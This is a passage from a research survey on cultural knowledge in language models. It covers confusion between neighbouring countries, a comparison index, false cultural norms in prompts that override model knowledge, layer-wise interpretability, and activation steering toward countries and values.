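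In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's nationality from a list of 99. Its accuracy reached 78%, and its mistakes tended to stay within the right region, such as guessing Belarusian for a Ukrainian. Such mistakes are reasonable when guessing from a name, but they would be a serious problem in a comparison between Ukraine and Belarus.

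### When the comparison inherits the confusion

If a model can't tell two neighbouring cultures apart, the formula will treat customs found in only one of them as shared by both. Ohashi and Iyatomi acknowledge more generally that the index inherits the model's biases.

In this example, Tunisia is the target, Morocco and Norway are the comparison countries, and nobody in Norway follows any of the three invented customs. One imaginary model gives the true figures. The other doesn't distinguish Tunisia from Morocco, so it gives both countries the average of their true figures.

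| Custom | True score, Tunisia | True score, Morocco | True index | Confused model's score for both | Confused model's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Tunisian | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Common in both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mostly Moroccan | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The confused model ranks the distinctively Tunisian custom below the one both countries share and level with the Moroccan one. Comparing with Morocco was supposed to separate the Tunisian custom from the shared one, but it can't do that in this case.

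Models rarely confuse two cultures this completely. A model that preserves half of the true difference, about the average in the everyday norms study, would give the Tunisian custom 0.49, still above the shared custom's 0.40. In this example, the order reverses only when the model preserves less than a third of the difference. The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest for pairs such as Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where none of the four models recovered the measured difference.

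The error may also be one-way, with the better-documented country replacing its neighbour. In the recipe titles, Morocco replaced Tunisia, and GPT-4 replaced North Korea with South Korea. If a model uses Moroccan figures for both countries, the Tunisian custom gets an index of 0.05 and the Moroccan custom gets 0.40. The user's list for "Tunisia" would then contain Moroccan customs.

The generality scores would not reveal the mistake, since two countries can score the same whether they share a custom or the model has confused them. Choosing neighbours by how similar the model's scores are would make the problem worse, because the countries it confuses would look the most alike.

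Only evidence from people can resolve this problem. A user could ask a few dozen Tunisians and Moroccans how common some customs are, and check whether the model's differences between the two countries match the differences in their answers. If they don't, the model's scores for that pair are no use, and the user needs human estimates or a different neighbour. Nobody seems to have run this check on generality scores. The studies of recipes, photographs and names suggest that the problem is likely, but they tested other tasks, mostly with older models.

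### When sharing is itself in dispute

Even perfect scores would not settle every case, because some countries disagree about whether they share a practice. Armenia alone nominated lavash, a thin flatbread, which UNESCO added to its heritage lists in 2014. Two years later, UNESCO accepted a joint nomination from Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey for flatbreads that include lavash. Algeria, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia, however, nominated couscous together, and UNESCO listed it in 2020.

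Disputes about origin need not affect the index, because an Armenian and an Azerbaijani who disagree about who invented lavash can still agree that people in both countries eat it.

Other disputes are about whether two practices are the same. "People bake thin flatbread" describes a custom found in a dozen countries, while "People slap the dough onto the wall of a clay oven and dry the bread for winter" fits fewer of them. Whoever writes the sentence therefore largely decides the result. Kimchi can likewise be described as a Korean dish or as one of many kinds of fermented vegetables. The language of the sentence can also affect the result, as it did in DeepSeek's answers about kimchi and in the BORSCH study of Russian and Ukrainian dishes.

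Choosing the comparison set can also mean taking sides. Suppose that borscht scores 0.9 in both Ukraine and Russia and 0.1 in France, Brazil and Japan. Ukraine's index is 0.53 against Russia, France and Brazil, and 0.80 if Japan replaces Russia. Many Ukrainians would feel that including Russia repeats an old claim that their culture is a branch of Russia's, while many Russians would feel that leaving Russia out hides something they eat every week. Both sides agree on who eats borscht, so no measure of distance can settle their disagreement about what that means.

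A researcher can at least make the choice visible by publishing the index both with and without the disputed neighbour, along with the generality score for each country. Readers in Kyiv and Moscow may still object to one of the two numbers, but they can see that the difference comes from including Russia.

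## Does the model lack the knowledge or fail to use it

A model that confuses Tunisia with Morocco may never have learned how the two differ, or it may have learned the difference and not apply it. This decides what prompting can achieve. Better wording can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. (A user can write the missing facts into the prompt, but a user who has the facts hardly needs the model's judgement.)

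A model can have local knowledge but fail to use it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered "orange". When they asked specifically about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

If the model lacks the knowledge, its answer should stay wrong however the user asks, until someone supplies the missing information. If it has the knowledge but fails to use it, some change that adds no facts about the culture should correct the answer, such as naming the country, asking for the reasoning first or deleting a misleading sentence.

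It is easier to show that a model has the relevant knowledge than to show that it doesn't. If a change of this kind reliably corrects the answers, the model already had the knowledge. If every such change fails, the knowledge may be missing, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

### Knowing the country but not acting on it

Measurement units are a good test of whether a model uses what it knows, because any current model has learned that Americans use Fahrenheit and the French use Celsius. The dataset in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* has 4,992 short conversations about pictures, written for users from ten countries. In 3,672 of them, the user ends by asking about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. Clues such as a name, a postcode or a shop reveal where the user lives. The models had to name the user's country and, separately,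 answer the user's question. The score for the answer depended only on its unit, not the number.

Without clues, the models almost never named the right country, but they guessed the right unit about 30 to 60% of the time. With one clue, they named the right country around 80% of the time, and with two clues, almost always. Their guesses of the unit improved much more slowly, even though the prompt told them to fit the answer to the user's cultural background.

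Another prompt told the models to work out the user's background before answering. With this prompt, the best model in each family chose the right unit about as often as it named the right country, or more often. Smaller models still lagged. The prompt contained no facts about any country, so the larger models must have had the knowledge already.

In a small follow-up, the researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could identify the country from the language alone nearly every time. But when the prompt contained only the translated question, the model gave 29% of the prices in US dollars.

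The same study also included questions with no official answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. One clue about the user's country changed one of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model wasn't adapting to any one culture. The conversations with one clue were also shorter than the neutral ones, which may explain part of the change. Here the model may lack the knowledge, since people seldom write down when they think evening begins.

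Veselovsky and colleagues measured the same gap for customs, cities and personal names. They compared English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" with the same questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and no country named. In most of the seven models, naming the country raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed most of the gap.

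However, every question had two options, one of them American. A model could do well by rejecting the American option, which takes much less knowledge than telling Turkish culture from Greek culture.

### When the prompt is wrong about the culture

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt contains a false claim about a culture. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, with norms taken from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the guide, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately. The prompt could name the country, state this norm, or state the opposite.

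Three open models gave advice in their own words. Two other models, which were not shown the claim in the prompt, then judged whether the advice matched the documented norm. The table shows how often it did.

| What the prompt contained besides the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
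| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Giving the models a false norm made their advice worse than giving them no information. In a separate test, the models only had to choose between two behaviours. When told only the country, they chose correctly 76 to 87% of the time, so multiple-choice tests make models look better than their ordinary advice does. When given a false norm, they chose correctly 29 to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

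To find out what had happened to the models' own knowledge, Arif and colleagues blocked the false norm inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it uses earlier words to interpret later ones. The researchers stopped the model from using the words of the norm to interpret anything after the user's message. They then compared scenarios the model had got right when only the country was named with those it had got wrong.

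| Advice matching the documented norm | Llama, previously right | Llama, previously wrong | Gemma, previously right | Gemma, previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False norm left in place | 25.5% | 7.3% | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 13.9% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

The false norm overrode the models' knowledge but did not erase it. When the norm was blocked, the models answered correctly on most of the questions they had previously got right, but on few of those they had got wrong. Qwen's design ruled out this method, but overwriting the norm inside the model had a similar effect. The share of matching advice rose from 53.3% to 93.4% where Qwen had previously been right, and fell slightly where it had been wrong.

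This result is partly true by construction, because a prompt can't change what a model has stored, and blocking a sentence in every layer is almost the same as leaving it out. Blocking only some layers is more informative. Blocking just four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the effect of blocking them all, and blocking six of Gemma's 48 had 86%. The norm therefore reaches the answer mainly through a few middle layers. True norms take effect in the same layers, and the models do little to check either kind against their stored knowledge.

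How often the advice matched the documented norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false one. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, 5 to 8% of the advice matched the documented norm. When the user expressed doubt about the false norm, the share was 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Putting the false norm before the country's name instead of after it also raised the share, by 21 to 33 percentage points.

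Naming the country lowered the share of matching advice from 28.4% to 17.9% for Llama and from 25.7% to 17.1% for Gemma, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The name seems to have made the claim more credible, because over 90% of each model's answers presented the advice as that country's custom.

Text in the prompt can therefore move a judgement away from the target culture as well as towards it. The risk is greatest when software adds passages from websites or guidebooks to the prompt, because these passages appear to have a source.

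Comparing with neighbours doesn't remove this risk. Suppose again that everyone in Japan and China lifts a bowl to their mouth and nobody in South Korea or the United States does, which gives Japan an index of 0.667. If a passage in the prompt wrongly says that South Koreans do it too, and the model raises South Korea's generality score to 0.9, the index falls to 0.367. The user can at least find the mistake by looking at South Korea's score.

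Arif and colleagues also trained the models further on good advice for each country. This improved the advice by 5 to 12 points when the prompt only named the country, but made the models even more likely to follow a false norm. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the share of matching advice to between 85% and 92% when the prompt stated a false norm. These examples worked equally well for eight countries left out of the training, so the models had learned how to treat a claim rather than facts about particular places.

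This training also caused a drop of 5 to 7 points when the norm was true. A model trained this way may also contradict a user who correctly describes a custom of their own community. No form of training raised the share above 79% when the prompt named only the country. That limit seems to reflect missing knowledge, although some of the guide's norms may be too general to have one right answer.

### From the region to the country

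Yu and colleagues' method, CulTrace, uses a second model to describe each layer of a model in words, which gives an idea of when the model settles on a culture. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked about the most common snacks at shopping malls in South Korea, the descriptions of its early layers were unrelated to the question. Those of layers 10 to 14 mentioned Japanese snacks, and Korean ones appeared at layer 18. The description of layer 22 mentioned hotteok, a filled pancake, which was also the model's final answer.

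On average, the right culture first appeared at layer 12.8 for China and 13.2 for the United States, but at 18.4 for Azerbaijan and 21.9 for Algeria.

For most cultures, the broader region appeared before the specific culture, which suggests how a model might confuse neighbouring cultures. If it starts from a broad category such as "North African food" and narrows this down late or incompletely, the details may come from whichever country in the region is most common in its training data. The questions named the country, so missing information in the prompt doesn't explain the delay.

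The model did arrive at a Korean snack, so passing through a neighbouring culture is not an error in itself. To show that a late switch causes wrong answers, researchers would have to change the middle layers and see whether the answers improve. The descriptions also come from a language model, whose own tendencies may partly explain why Japan appears so often.

Arif and colleagues studied the same Llama model and found that false norms take effect mainly in layers 12 to 15, earlier than the layers where Algeria typically appears. Perhaps a false claim about a less documented country influences the answer before the model has settled on the country. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different questions and methods, but it would fit the finding that models resisted false norms somewhat more often for countries they had more knowledge of.

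### Steering without words

Activation steering controls a model by changing its internal state instead of its prompt. In each layer, the internal state is a long list of numbers. A researcher records these numbers for many prompts of one kind, such as prompts that begin with "I live in Turkey", and for the same prompts without that phrase. The average difference between the two sets is a direction, v. While the model answers a new question, software adds a multiple of this direction to the state h:

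new state = h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the answers the opposite way. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work for someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service.

Steering can also show whether a model has knowledge that it doesn't use. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated a steering direction using only questions about personal names. Adding this direction raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43% to 67%. Naming the country in the prompt raised it to 100%.

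Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, got better results from steering in creative writing. They calculated directions for 22 countries and had two models judge which of two texts better reflected the target culture. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons against a prompt containing "I am from [country]", and lost 24%. For Thailand it won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three. For Egypt it won five and lost 11, but steering combined with the country's name won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have rare cultural knowledge and need a better way of bringing it out, though this varies by culture.

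The comparison somewhat favoured steering. "I am from Thailand" is not a request for a story set in Thailand, and the researchers chose each country's steering strength by looking for one that scored higher than that phrase. The judging models may also have given texts higher scores for including many local references.

The direction for Japan was Japan's typical internal pattern minus the average pattern of the other 21 countries. The Conceptual Cultural Index uses the same subtraction and has the same weakness when the list of countries is long. China and South Korea are only two of the 21, so most of what they share with Japan remains in the direction. Steering towards Japan did make the texts more similar to the patterns for South Korea and China. Subtracting only the neighbours' patterns might make the three easier to tell apart.

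*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) reports a similar problem with Ghana and Nigeria. At a moderate strength, steering towards Ghana produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. At a higher strength, the Nigerian share fell to 15.0%. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) acknowledges that directions calculated from text in different languages can't separate regions that share a language.

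### Moving one value moves another

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered values rather than factual knowledge. It used the same map of cultural values as Tao and colleagues. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. One of the 600 dilemmas was whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Half the dilemmas were used to calculate the steering directions and half to test them, on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

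Steering along one axis also moved the answers along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio:

entanglement = movement along the other axis ÷ movement along the intended axis

The ratio is 0 if only the intended value moves, and 1 if the side effect is as large as the intended effect. It was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Combining steering with a prompt about the country lowered these figures to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74. On average, the combination also brought the answers closer to the survey results than either method alone.

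The two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this. But if both axes have a similar spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only about 0.47 units higher on the other. The side effect in the models is larger, although noise may inflate it because the ratio ignores the direction of the side movement.

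Some side effects of steering are reasonable. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that, with the better steering methods, pushing a model towards one value also strengthens compatible values and weakens opposing ones, as psychological theory predicts. This is a problem for countries that depart from the general pattern, such as Russia, which combines fairly secular values with an emphasis on survival. Steering that raises secular values and self-expression together would misrepresent it. Steering therefore does well on responsiveness and poorly on containment. It also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by 1 to 3 points for Llama and Qwen and by 4 to 8 for Gemma.

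Steering doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, but it can depend on the format of the answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) calculated a steering direction from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". After they reassigned the letters, steering towards "expected" still favoured C more than the letter that now meant "expected". On another set of social norms, the effect followed the meaning rather than the letter. This problem is less likely to affect Dang and colleagues' results, because they shuffled the letters and calculated their directions from the text of the options.

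### Which failures each explanation accounts for

A failure to use knowledge explains the wrong units, the orange pumpkins and most of the damage from false norms, because in each case models answered correctly without being given new facts. It probably also explains much of the effect of language, since a model that attributes a dish to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian has evidently learned both associations.

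Missing knowledge is the better explanation when many changes of prompt barely help. In the everyday norms study, changing the prompt largely failed to reduce compression, although translating it restored some of the lost variation. Missing knowledge also fits the results of *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which covers a people living mainly in south-eastern Nigeria. When models had to answer in their own words, most did about as badly in English as in Igbo. They did better on the same 59 questions when they could choose from a list, which may mean they had some knowledge or could rule out the wrong options.

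The model probably confuses neighbouring cultures both because it lacks knowledge and because it fails to use what it has. For well-documented countries such as Japan and South Korea, it may know the differences but still start from what the region has in common, so naming the country, steering the model or asking it to reason step by step could help. For Tunisia or Algeria, the model may not know the differences, and a comparison set can't supply them because the formula relies on the model's own confused judgements.

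The studies of internal states used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the balance between missing and unused knowledge may be different in the strongest models. Qwen, the largest of the three models in CultureLens, showed knowledge of the most norms and was also the hardest to mislead.

A user can often find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it by asking open questions about a practice in each country. The prompt should name the country, make no claims about its customs and let the model reason before it answers. If the model answers these questions correctly but gets the real task wrong, the task's prompt needs work. If it is wrong in every format, rewording is unlikely to help, and the user should ask people who live in the country.
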